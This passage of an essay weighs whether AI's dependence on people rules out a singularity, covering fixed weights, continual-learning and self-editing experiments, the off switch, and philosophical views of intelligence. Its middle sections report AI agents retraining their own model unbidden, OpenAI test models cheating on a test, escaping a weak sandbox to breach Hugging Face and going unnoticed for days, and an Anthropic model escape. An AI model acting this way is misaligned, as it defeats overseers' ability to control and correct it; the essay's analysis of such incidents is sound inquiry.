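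The last point is weaker than it seems, because where a goal is stored doesn't show who wrote it. An agent can write a new goal into its own notes, and the software will feed it back to the agent just as it would a goal written by a person. To show that AI still depends on people for direction, a critic has to trace the goal to a human request, which is usually possible today.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of an AI would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to be "setting its own goals and intents" and able to sustain itself. Jackson therefore requires that AI stop depending on people for supplies as well as direction, which neither Good nor Vinge did.

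Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, disputes the idea that AI's role in AI research is new. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he says that people have been improving their tools with other tools since "the flint and iron age", and that programmers have long done the same with compilers, which turn human-readable code into machine instructions. Yet he accepts that a time when AI improves mainly by coding and optimising itself is "slowly arriving". His comparison with earlier tools fails if AI agents begin to choose which improvements to try, because programmers decide what a compiler compiles.

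Marcus argues mostly that people still control AI, and his argument about the off switch is discussed below. He also points out that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have been quietly hiring people again. This shows that employers still need people, but it doesn't show that AI needs people to run it. A company might rehire support staff because its chatbots handle angry customers badly, even if the chatbots ran without human help.

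### What fixed weights are

Bostrom's remark about the recruit who is always on their first day, and Riemer and Peter's claim that a model learns nothing from what it does, both come from how language models run. When someone types a question, the following happens:

1. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. The model combines these numbers with its weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every token that could come next.
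3. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.
4. This repeats until the answer is complete. The text has grown, but every weight has the value it had at the start.

In training, by contrast, the weights move. The model predicts the next token of a text whose continuation is already known, and a program measures the error. Call the error L. For each weight w, the program calculates how L would change if w rose slightly, and then nudges w in the direction that reduces L:

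w_new = w_old − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step over enormous amounts of text. Ordinary use does not include this step, so a model that spends a week debugging a company's software has the same weights on Friday as on Monday.

The model can still use text it has just received. If a user mentions that a colleague is on leave, the model takes this into account while the sentence stays in its context window (the text it can process at once), but a new conversation starts without this information.

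### Notes outside the model

Developers get round this by letting agents keep notes. An agent can save a file that says which tests failed and why, and the software loads the file at the start of the next session. When a long task fills the context window, the model writes a summary and continues from it. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on where these techniques are heading, treats the two as the same thing because in both the model writes "compressed information to pass to a future instance" of itself. An agent may still start each session like Bostrom's recruit on their first day, but it has notes from the previous session.

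*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how far notes can replace learning by comparing eight ways of updating a model with eight billion weights. Two changed only text, either by rewriting the model's instructions or by keeping a playbook of lessons. Others retrained the weights, and two compressed what the model had read. The researchers gave the model unrelated tasks in software tool use, then finance, then biology. Rewriting the instructions raised its score on the finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain vanished after the method was applied to biology. The only method that ended at or above its starting score on all three was a form of retraining in which the model also learns to stay close to its own earlier answers.

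Notes did better on chains of actions inside a web application, where each step changed what the model faced next. There, both the playbook and ordinary retraining beat the untouched model at every chain length, although success fell as chains grew longer. Notes therefore seem good enough for keeping track of a job in progress but poor for building up several separate skills. Bostrom is right that something is missing, but "always their first day" exaggerates the gap.

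### Learning in the weights

The obvious remedy is to keep training a model after its release. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether a model retains earlier facts as it learns new ones. They trained a small model on twenty invented facts, such as a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C, one after another, and then asked it about the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, and 46% when they had taught each with 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

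In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues found that teaching later facts through varied examples instead of repetition raised accuracy on an old fact by about 38 percentage points. Changing how they had first taught the old fact made no clear difference. The model also retained traces of forgotten facts. When it failed every question about a fact taught by repetition, the fact's original statement typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given it. Forgetting on this scale is still crippling for an assistant that is supposed to learn every day, but engineers may be able to reduce it because it depends heavily on the teaching method.

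There is also a commercial reason to keep weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is "loss of certification", not computing time. Safety reviews, benchmark results and outside approvals apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights change overnight, a hospital that approved the model on Monday is using an unapproved one on Tuesday. To this extent, weights stay fixed because the people who deploy AI want a model they can check once and rely on afterwards.

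#### A model that edits itself

Riemer and Peter wrote in July that a model never edits its own weights on the fly. In November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment that comes close to a counterexample. The researchers gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice math problems, and tools for running code and testing itself. They blocked the usual training calculation, so the model had to work out for itself what was going wrong and write new values. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, to about 64%. The model also repaired a copy of itself that the researchers had deliberately damaged.

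The result has limits that matter for the singularity:

- The model doing the editing stayed fixed throughout each session. It edited a copy, which could then replace the model in use.
- Each session started again from the original weights, so one edit did not build on another. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit.
- Part of the improvement came from finishing more answers before the length limit. On one problem the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times, and the edited model gave an answer. This is a useful repair but doesn't show that the model learned new mathematics.
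- The three smaller models in the same family either made no edit or broke themselves. One fell from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues also set up the sessions, marked the practice answers and supplied the tools. The model still depended on people for training, but for a few hours on a single chip rather than a full training run. Their experiment shows that a language model can improve its own weights, but not that it can start the process without people.

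Another experiment weakens even the claim that people initiate AI's work. The security company Irregular gave a coding agent a routine maintenance job. According to Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, the agent retrained and replaced the model that powered later copies of itself, although nobody had told it to train anything. A defender of the dependence argument can correctly answer that people assigned the original job and left the agent able to retrain the model. But the agent made the decision to do so, and no person chose the steps that followed the original assignment.

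Some researchers expected faster progress. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as predicting that continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from experience, would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* suggests that AGI may arrive sooner than expected if existing techniques work at larger scale. The studies above all used models far smaller than the leading ones, and their results fall well short of Douglas's prediction. But they suggest that fixed weights are a temporary feature of today's products, so an argument that relies on fixed weights may be correct in 2026 and no longer apply a few years later.

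### The dispute over Hugging Face

Both sides cite the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models that were being tested. Many of the critics consider the phrase "went rogue" in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) misleading.

Riemer and Peter object that the phrase "going rogue" shifts blame from the company's engineering to the technology. They think the models were trying to solve the test they had been given, in a way that OpenAI had failed to prevent. Marcus stresses that a person at OpenAI launched the exercise without the company's usual safeguards in place. He argues that a system that needs such a head start doesn't count as uncontrollable. Crowcroft, who had helped to design an isolated system for confidential health data, told Live Science that the test environment "wasn't properly sandboxed", meaning isolated, and that engineers isolate systems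 competently all the time. Jackson accepts that the models crossed a boundary but says that they were still pursuing a task that people had given them.

Musk cited the breach as one of the advances that he said had put humanity in the singularity. OpenAI didn't go that far, but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in late August, it called the breach a "warning shot" and said that AI agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

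Both descriptions of the breach are accurate, because "direction" can mean choosing the final goal or choosing how to reach it. People chose the final goal, which was to pass the test, but nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. Similarly, a sales manager who sets a quota hasn't told anyone to meet it by bribing a customer. The manager may still be to blame for setting an impossible quota and checking nothing, which is roughly what Riemer and Peter say of OpenAI.

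OpenAI's investigation supports the critics on motive. A main cause of the attack was that the agents were trying to cheat on their test, and the company found that continuing it did not improve their scores. It also found that some agents took on goals from one another, and some stopped working on their own tasks to seek things that might help the group. This is still far from an AI having an independent purpose, since the whole effort grew out of the test. But Jackson's statement that the setting of goals "didn't happen at all", made a month before these findings could have been known, now looks too strong.

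The breach is weak evidence for a singularity in any sense. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) took it to show that models can increasingly carry out complex operations, particularly when developers remove the safeguards, which is a claim about skill in one field. But Crowcroft's explanation doesn't remove the worry about control, because even if the isolation was poor, the models found the weakness before the people in charge did. Anthropic disclosed a similar escape by its own model at the end of July, so careless engineering at a single company can't fully explain these incidents.

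### The off switch

Marcus's strongest point is that people can still switch AI off. If he is right, Musk is wrong to speak of a point of no return. OpenAI's response to the breach supports Marcus's point, since the company stopped the tests and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible.

The switch worked throughout, but for more than a week nobody knew there was a reason to use it. By OpenAI's account, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, and no alert led OpenAI to investigate until 19 July. It made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. Some staff had noticed troubling behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July were unaware of its significance.

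Switching off an AI also means stopping every copy of it. A company can stop a model that runs only on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and no single person can switch off all the copies. OpenAI expects openly available models to reach similar abilities soon.

Marcus writes that greed is the main reason people don't shut AI off. He means this as a criticism of the companies, but it also implies that people may leave AI running even when they could easily shut it off. Businesses that have rebuilt their work around AI would lose a great deal by stopping.

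*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the breach as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Its sponsors evidently fear that AI could escape control, but the law would be worth passing only if people can still build a switch that works. The bill's reporting rules cover only events outside structured testing, so they might not apply to a repeat of the July breach.

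However reliable the switch is, it is evidence that people control AI, not that they are more capable than it. A prison guard can lock up a chess champion without being better at chess. If "singularity" means that AI has surpassed people in ability, Marcus's argument doesn't show that it hasn't arrived.

### Does a singularity require independence?

The critics mostly assume the first premise of the syllogism. Whether it is true depends on which of the four senses of "singularity" they mean.

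If "singularity" means that AI exceeds human abilities, it can arrive while people still run AI. A system could outperform every scientist alive and still need people to ask the questions and pay for its electricity. Vinge's routes to the singularity include human-machine teams, in which people are part of the superhuman mind and it needs them by design.

A system can also be unpredictable without being independent of people. People direct, build and maintain financial markets at every step, and they still can't foresee a crash. The Collisons say only that the world has become harder to predict and that business trends have shifted, so the argument that AI depends on people has no bearing on their claim.

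If "singularity" means that AI improves itself, it does require some independence from people. By definition, AI that recursively improves itself no longer depends much on people to train it or check its changes, because a system that must wait for people to approve each change isn't improving itself. The best support for this in the older literature is Vinge's remark in 2001 that the creative impetus would no longer come from people. But neither Vinge nor Good required machines to mine their own metals, and AI could still depend on people for supplies long after an intelligence explosion had begun. The researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI that could maintain and copy itself if every human died, which is a much later milestone.

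The argument is strongest if the singularity is defined as people losing control of AI. People control an AI that they can stop whenever they like, so a singularity in this sense requires AI that can keep running without their consent. Such an AI could still depend on their labour. A dictator depends on soldiers, cooks and tax collectors, who could end the regime if they all refused to work. They still don't control the dictator, because each of them would have to trust the others to refuse at the same time. People could likewise go on running the power stations for an AI that they could no longer restrain. The critics therefore need to show that people can use AI's dependence on them to control it, and the off switch is their best example.

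In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a recent rereading of Good's 1965 paper, jefftk (2026) wrote that making our last invention "relinquishes our influence over the future". But an intelligence explosion that began with Good's docile machine would meet Good's definition and fail Jackson's.

#### Dependence as a brake

Critics can make their case without the first premise, that a singularity requires independence by definition. They can argue instead that human steps slow everything down, so change can't outpace people as long as AI needs them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, described this slowdown in an interview, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He said that a model may write far more code than a person, but this "doesn't make you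 100X more productive", because researchers then have to wait for the work that models do badly. The weaknesses he named included poor judgement and models' inability to check themselves well enough.

Simple arithmetic shows how strong the brake is. Suppose that people must still do a share h of the work on a project at their old speed, and that AI does the rest s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

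1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If people keep a tenth of the work and AI does the rest a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could make it at most ten times faster. This explains how AI can produce huge amounts of code without explosive growth in research progress. Unlike the syllogism, this argument doesn't depend on how anyone defines the singularity.

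Even with people involved in every project, a ninefold acceleration of science would easily meet Clark's standard, which requires only that progress become hard to keep up with. The limit would also rise if people did less of the work. If they handed over half of their remaining tenth, the maximum speedup would go from tenfold to twentyfold, and it would double again each time they halved their share. Schulman himself expected each new model to catch up with people in some of the areas where it lagged. So the strength of this version of the argument depends on how much of AI research people still have to do themselves and how quickly that share is shrinking.

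## The view that a system dependent on people is not truly intelligent

Some critics argue that a system that depends on people as AI does has no real intelligence of its own, however quickly the human share of AI research shrinks. If they are right, AI can't surpass human intelligence, because it has no real intelligence to compare with ours. A singularity in Chalmers's core sense would then be impossible with this technology.

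Critics give at least three reasons for this view: AI originates nothing, its intelligence belongs to the people it learned from, and nothing matters to it. Each reason rests on a different kind of dependence, so an advance that answers one may not answer the others.

### Lovelace and the Analytical Engine

The complaint that machines originate nothing is older than working computers. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage began to design the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that would have taken its instructions from punched cards. He never completed it. In 1843 Ada Lovelace translated an article about the engine and wrote in her *Notes by the Translator* that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She wrote that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and that it could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate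 any new truth.

Later writers turned the remark into an argument against machine intelligence:

1. An intelligent system can originate something, such as an idea or a method that nobody gave it.
2. A machine does only what people know how to order it to do.
3. So a machine is not intelligent.

Lovelace stated only the second premise, and only about one machine. She began the same note by warning readers against exaggerating the engine's powers, and against undervaluing it once the first excitement had passed. In another note she suggested that the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could work on. She also pointed out that the engine can compute a formula's value without anyone having worked it out first. So by "originate" she must have meant working out how to get a new result, rather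 than producing one.

Her main worked example makes the difference clear. The Bernoulli numbers are a sequence of fractions that turn up in many parts of mathematics, and Lovelace labelled them B₁, B₃, B₅ and so on. She used an equation that ties each number to the earlier ones:

0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

The A's depend only on n. For n = 1, A₀ is −1/6, which gives B₁ = 1/6. For n = 2, A₀ is −3/10 and A₁ is 2, so 0 = −3/10 + 2 × 1/6 + B₃, which gives B₃ = −1/30. The engine could have gone on like this indefinitely and would eventually have reached numbers that nobody had calculated. But all of the mathematical insight came from the people who derived the equation and from Lovelace, who set out the order of the operations.

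This version of the objection assumes an extreme form of direction dependence, in which people supply every step as well as the goal. A language model fits this description badly, unlike a pocket calculator. Engineers choose the training data and the rule that adjusts the weights, but none of them writes the steps by which a model translates a German joke into English, or would know how to. Anyone who keeps the objection has to say that learning from examples is an indirect way of following instructions, which shifts the argument from the engineers to the people who wrote the examples.

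A better AI could originate something if "originate" means finding a truth or a method that nobody had before. AI's contributions to mathematics, which Clark cited in his October lecture, suggest that it has begun to do so. Alan Turing used a looser standard when he replied to Lovelace in 1950 that machines often surprised him. But if "originate" means producing something that owes nothing to what people put in, no machine that people build could qualify, however brilliant its work, and the objection is true only because it has become a statement about who made the machine.

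### Borrowed intelligence

Some critics think AI is like a student who copies a friend's brilliant essay and so hands in intelligent work without showing any intelligence. Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental harms, made the best-known statement of this kind in *Atlas of AI* (2021), where she argued that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent". She wrote that AI systems can't discern anything without extensive training on large datasets, or without rules and rewards that someone has set beforehand. She told MIT Technology Review (2021) that AI comes from "the most material parts of the Earth's crust", from human labour, and from everything that people say and photograph.

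Crawford opens with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Investigators found that Hans was watching the questioner, who unconsciously tensed and relaxed as the taps approached the right number. Hans couldn't answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. Crawford uses the story to argue against two myths: that enough training can turn a nonhuman system into something like a human mind, and that intelligence exists independently of its surroundings.

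Crawford's account covers supply dependence as well as training dependence, but only training dependence threatens AI's claim to intelligence. The copper in a data centre shows that AI is a physical thing, and this has no bearing on whether it can reason. The relevant argument is narrower:

1. Whatever seems intelligent in a model's answers came from people, chiefly those who wrote its training text and rated its earlier answers.
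2. Passing on other people's intelligence is not the same as having any.
3. So the model has no intelligence of its own.

The amount of human work involved makes the first premise plausible. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which calls ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", estimates that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, learned from about 200 billion words. Someone who read 200 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 5,700 years to read them all.

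#### Models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, March 2025) makes the strongest case for the second premise. It groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that other people have accumulated. Its best example is a job applicant who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. The applicant is in a "technically mediated relationship" with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers, even though the applicant seems to be dealing with a clever machine. The chatbot's personality is a convenient fiction, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

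If language models work like markets, high test scores alone can't refute this view, despite the objection that models do too many things too well to be mere go-betweens. The price of copper reflects what thousands of people know about mines, strikes and the demand for wire, and a buyer can act on it without knowing any of those things. A market therefore handles more information than any trader could, yet nobody concludes that it has a superior mind. A language model could likewise outdo every individual at many tasks and still be a very good way of pooling what people know.

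Farrell and colleagues described intelligent agents, such as people and other animals, as able to perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise these models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. They accepted that an artificial system might one day do the same, since human brains already do. But they thought that all artificial systems were still very far from this, and that adding data and computing power would not turn large models into intelligent agents.

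The article contrasts large models with "more agentive systems", such as robotics, but agents have since made that distinction harder to draw. A coding agent has a large model at its core, yet it runs a program, sees it crash and tries something else. This is a modest form of acting on the world and changing one's mind. The agent still falls short of the standard because its fixed weights mean it keeps little of what it has learned beyond its notes, and because people still set most of its goals. But it is no longer obvious that it belongs with library catalogues, where Farrell and colleagues put language models.

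The case of Clever Hans suggests that asking a question nobody can yet answer is a better test than setting exam questions. A system that only picks up answers from people should fail, as Hans did. Farrell and colleagues make a related prediction, that models will be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new. A correct answer to an open question would show that a model can do more than pass on an existing answer. It would not quite settle the matter, because Farrell and colleagues expect large models to help people find unknown connections between fields, and one could describe many discoveries that way. But the more such a connection looks like a new idea, the harder it is to call it borrowed.

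Cosma Shalizi, who co-wrote the article, later wrote in his online notebook that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi 2025). In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, he and Henry Farrell call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They think there has been a singularity, but that it began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution and AI is a further stage of it. They also point out that, with the right access to a model and its training text, one can trace an output back to particular sources and their authors. Users usually can't see these connections, so they have the illusion of dealing with "just the machine and not an assemblage of people".

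#### Hidden workers and generous readers

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) supports the argument from labour in *Artificial Intelligence* by citing a research firm's estimate that about 80% of the effort in making a machine-learning product is work on data, such as labelling pictures. Companies often pay very little for this work. She also lists supposedly automatic systems that people were quietly helping to run. Workers in India handled purchases at Amazon's shops without checkouts, and remote operators in Mexico took over self-driving cars in the United States when necessary.

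Labelling a model's training data and making a product's decisions behind the scenes have different implications for whether the system is intelligent. If someone in India decides what a shopper has taken off the shelf, the intelligence in that decision is a person's, and the automatic shop is partly a sham. A worker who labelled pictures three years ago helped train a model, but isn't looking at the picture it classifies today. Hidden operators are strong evidence against particular products, but they can't show that a model has no ability of its own when it runs unattended.

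Bender also argues that readers supply some of the intelligence themselves. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that worked by simple rules. If the user typed "You hate me", it could answer "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was a program, yet asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. According to Bender, people understand language by asking what the speaker must have been trying to convey, so they automatically imagine a mind behind any fluent text. This is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot is intelligent, but it doesn't explain results that don't depend on a reader's interpretation, such as whether code written by a model runs.

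### Nothing at stake

Even an AI with plenty of original ideas would not satisfy critics who think that intelligence belongs to beings with something to lose. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to pursue goals that matter to the one pursuing them.
2. Things matter only to a system that has to act in order to go on existing.
3. People keep AI systems in existence, and the systems don't have to do anything about it.
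4. So nothing matters to an AI system, and it is not intelligent.

#### From metabolism to caring

The second premise comes from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory that living things are autopoietic, or self-producing. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) briefly defines an autopoietic system as a network that produces its own components and its own boundary. A cell, for example, takes in nutrients through its membrane, and chemical reactions turn them into new parts, including the enzymes that drive the reactions and the material of the membrane. The membrane holds everything together so that the reactions can continue. If either the reactions or the membrane fails, so does the other. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars and relies on outside contractors to mend its roof. A data centre is like the factory in this respect, because it produces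 answers while technicians replace its chips.

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas thought that things can be good or bad for a being because it has needs. An animal stays alive only by continually replacing its matter, so it must find food or die. Nothing is good or bad for a stone, which stays the same stone simply by keeping the matter it has.

The American philosopher John Haugeland applied a similar thought to computers in the late 1970s, complaining that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers don't care. To follow a story, for example, a reader has to grasp why a mother minds that her child is late home. Haugeland doubted that a system with no life of its own could really understand such things, however much information it held.

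Riemer and Peter revived the argument in their University of Sydney article. Human goals, they wrote, arise from our need to eat, sleep and belong, while an AI model has "no stake in anything". They admitted that it would draft a contract better than nearly everyone. But they deny that people and machines share a single scale of intelligence, so on their view AI can neither surpass human intelligence nor fall short of it.

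#### Whether language models are agents

Barandiaran and Almendros turn the argument into conditions that one can check. They hold that an agent in the full sense meets three:

- Individuality: it produces or at least sustains itself, and so sets itself apart from its surroundings.
- Normativity: its own survival determines what counts as good or bad for it.
- Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its actions, and it steers them by those standards.

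A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds and repairs it, which makes sugar good for it and some other chemicals poisonous, and it moves itself. A hospital patient whom a nurse turns over in bed benefits from the movement but isn't its source, so in that respect the patient isn't acting. Barandiaran and Almendros add that people sustain habits and an identity as well as a body. This is why someone can care about writing a good philosophy paper even though it doesn't nourish the body.

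They conclude that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and largely fails the third. People maintain it, its standards come from a training formula that engineers chose, and nothing happens to it if it answers badly. It does nothing until it is prompted. They allow that agents with tools and memory get closer to the third condition, because their earlier outputs shape what they do next.

Their claim that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look is dated. Their own description of newer "reasoning" models includes planning and checking steps that developers have built in, so such a model can catch an error without a user's help. Defenders of the argument can reply that training also supplied the standard by which the answer counts as an error. This is true, and better performance doesn't weaken this part of the case.

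Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models easily count as agents on a rival theory, which treats thinking as drawing inferences from representations of the world. They also deny only that the models have agency, not that they have intelligence. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had called such systems agency without intelligence, and they reverse the phrase, proposing "(collective) intelligence without agency". They therefore support the claim that nothing matters to a language model but reject the first premise above, that intelligence requires goals of one's own.

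This version of the objection rests mainly on supply dependence, and also on direction dependence, since people provide the goals. Greater ability would not meet it, because a model that could outthink every scientist would have no more at stake than a weak one. A different sort of system might, and Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of a genuine digital agent, though threatening a program with deletion would probably not be enough for them. An agent that had to earn the rent for its own servers would face something like hunger, but somebody else would still have built it and imposed that requirement. Cotra's self-sufficient AI, which could maintain and copy itself without people, would come much closer to meeting the objection.

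It isn't clear that anyone should want to build a system with real agency. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of it may be "an intended safety feature", because a system that can create its own standards is also "open to revolt".

#### Whether language models are alive

If need comes from being alive, could AI be alive? Arend Hintze, who works on artificial life, addressed this question in November 2026. Scientists have no agreed definition of life, so Hintze sorted the proposed definitions into five families and compared language models with each.

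| Definition | What life requires | How language models compare |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | Maintaining order by using energy | Not very different from organisms |
| Chemical (the "chemoton") | A metabolism, a membrane and a store of information | They have only the information |
| Autopoietic | Producing one's own parts and boundary | Close, but they don't build their own boundary |
| Darwinian | Reproducing with inherited variation, so that selection can act | Open to experiment |
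| Holistic | Enough of a cluster of typical properties | No sharp test |

Hintze's verdict on autopoiesis is generous. He bases it on language models now writing some of the code and training data that go into language models. But a model that writes training data is helping people make a different model, rather than renewing itself as a cell does.

Hintze tested the Darwinian definition of life without its usual requirement that life be chemical. He found that very small language models can meet it. They produced offspring that also reproduced, the offspring inherited copying errors, and selection improved them. One line of descent evolved a perfect strategy for a simple game of catching falling blocks. But copying a large model's file produces an exact duplicate, with no variation for selection to act on. A large model can instead train a successor on its own output, but in Hintze's test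 the successor recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard benchmarks. He concluded that this kind of reproduction is technically and economically infeasible for large models, at least for now.

He also considered the objection that these programs depend on machines they didn't make, and answered that no known organism builds itself unaided. Viruses, for example, use their host's machinery. The Darwinian test doesn't directly address Jonas's argument, however, because it measures whether a population can evolve, not whether anything is good or bad for its members. In one experiment, selection favoured a sterile variant that took very few resources to produce, and the variant drove its population extinct. Hintze also agrees with an earlier critic that a model's fluency is no evidence of whether it is alive. This supports those who doubt that chatbots are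 living things, but it also suggests that clever behaviour can occur without life, which is a problem for the view that intelligence requires life.

### How much a definition of intelligence should require

The argument from need therefore depends on its first premise, and many AI researchers would reject it. They define intelligence by success at tasks, and the best-known formula comes from the researcher Marcus Hutter:

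Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. Suppose there are only two environments, with K = 1 and K = 3, and an agent earns 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Its intelligence is then ½ × 0.8 + ⅛ × 0.4 = 0.45. The formula has no term for who built the agent, who gave it the task or who pays for its electricity, so depending on people doesn't lower its score.

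In *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2021) objected that definitions like this are too weak to capture even an insect's intelligence. They argued that a fixed description of the environment leaves out active perception, such as a predator tracking its prey across changing ground, and that adding up rewards step by step can't reproduce the erratic rewards of a fruit fly's life. The first complaint is unfair to Hutter, whose environments respond to what the agent does. Their stronger point is that programs that maximise reward, such as the game-playing system AlphaZero, showed nothing like the flexibility of termites colonising a house.

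They preferred a standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted machines that could move around in changing environments and sense them well enough for "the necessary maintenance of life and reproduction". This builds need into intelligence from the start. Landgrebe and Smith then argued that no machine could meet even this standard, because the natural world consists of complex systems with three troublesome properties:

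- The relevant variables change. A child who learns to play tag starts behaving in ways that no earlier description of the child covered.
- Observation doesn't reveal stable laws. Patterns form among children in a playground, but they can dissolve at any moment for any number of reasons.
- Behaviour depends on context. A housefly that flies competently outdoors becomes erratic behind a window pane.

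A trained system needs examples that represent what it will encounter later, and Landgrebe and Smith held that complex systems can't provide them. Their argument is therefore about dependence on training, and they thought no improvement in AI would help without a fundamental change in mathematics. They used the same reasoning against Chalmers, who had argued that people should be able to produce intelligence because evolution did. They replied that nobody knows how to engineer the drive to survive built into every animal, or how to imitate evolution outside highly artificial conditions. Hintze's block-catching programs don't refute this, since the conditions were artificial and the result was narrow.

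Their predictions have fared badly. In 2021 they called a machine that could converse spontaneously at length "unreachable", and they gave driving through downtown San Francisco as an example of a task no AI could do. A few years later Barandiaran and Almendros, who are not AI enthusiasts, wrote that ordinary conversations with language models are indistinguishable from conversations with people. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers around San Francisco, though remote staff sometimes help them. The mistake seems to be inferring that no machine can cope with something because nobody can model it exactly. Bees, for example, usually get home without an exact model of the weather.

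Brooks's phrase, as Landgrebe and Smith quote it, described what he hoped to build, but they turned it into a definition of intelligence. By that definition, a bee is intelligent, but a system that made discoveries in every science would not be if it needed a technician to repair its cooling.

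## The view that dependence does not count against intelligence

Researchers who define intelligence by success at tasks don't consider an AI system less intelligent because people have to repair its cooling. Needing help to keep running doesn't take away a system's abilities, just as relying on a piano tuner doesn't make a concert pianist less skilled.

### Success at goals

Hutter's formula is a mathematical version of a definition that he and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, stated in words in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They looked for what earlier definitions had in common, and collected more than 70 of them, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Nearly all described an individual dealing with something outside itself. They often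 linked intelligence to success, which implies a goal, and to learning, which implies situations the individual couldn't have fully anticipated.

Neither the formula nor the definition covers how an agent stays in existence. One of the older definitions, by the psychologist Anne Anastasi, did mention survival, describing intelligence as the abilities required for "survival and advancement within a particular culture". But she meant survival among other people, which Legg and Hutter could easily include because a culture is part of an agent's environment.

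The agent doesn't have to choose its own goals either. Researchers can't explain to a rat what they want it to do, so they reward it when it does the right thing. Legg and Hutter used the same method for machines, which might not understand instructions. In one of their examples, a player repeatedly guesses whether a toss of two coins will give zero, one or two heads, and wins both coins for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads nine times out of ten, two heads turn up 81% of the time and one head only 18%, so a player who notices the bias and switches to two heads wins more than four times as often as one who doesn't. Noticing the bias is a small sign of intelligence, even though somebody else invented the game, supplied the coins and decided what counts as winning.

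This definition removes dependence as an objection, but it doesn't show that today's AI is intelligent. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that the measure is purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. No program can work out the complexity of every environment, so nobody can calculate a language model's exact score. Legg and Hutter also cared about how quickly an agent learns. They thought that solving a hard problem immediately could be a sign of experience rather than intelligence, and this could be true of a language model trained on most of the textbooks.

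### Judging AI as we judge people

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist made a more direct case in *Nature*. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. They used "general intelligence" to mean the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, across many fields and with real depth in each. They admitted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but thought that people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't.

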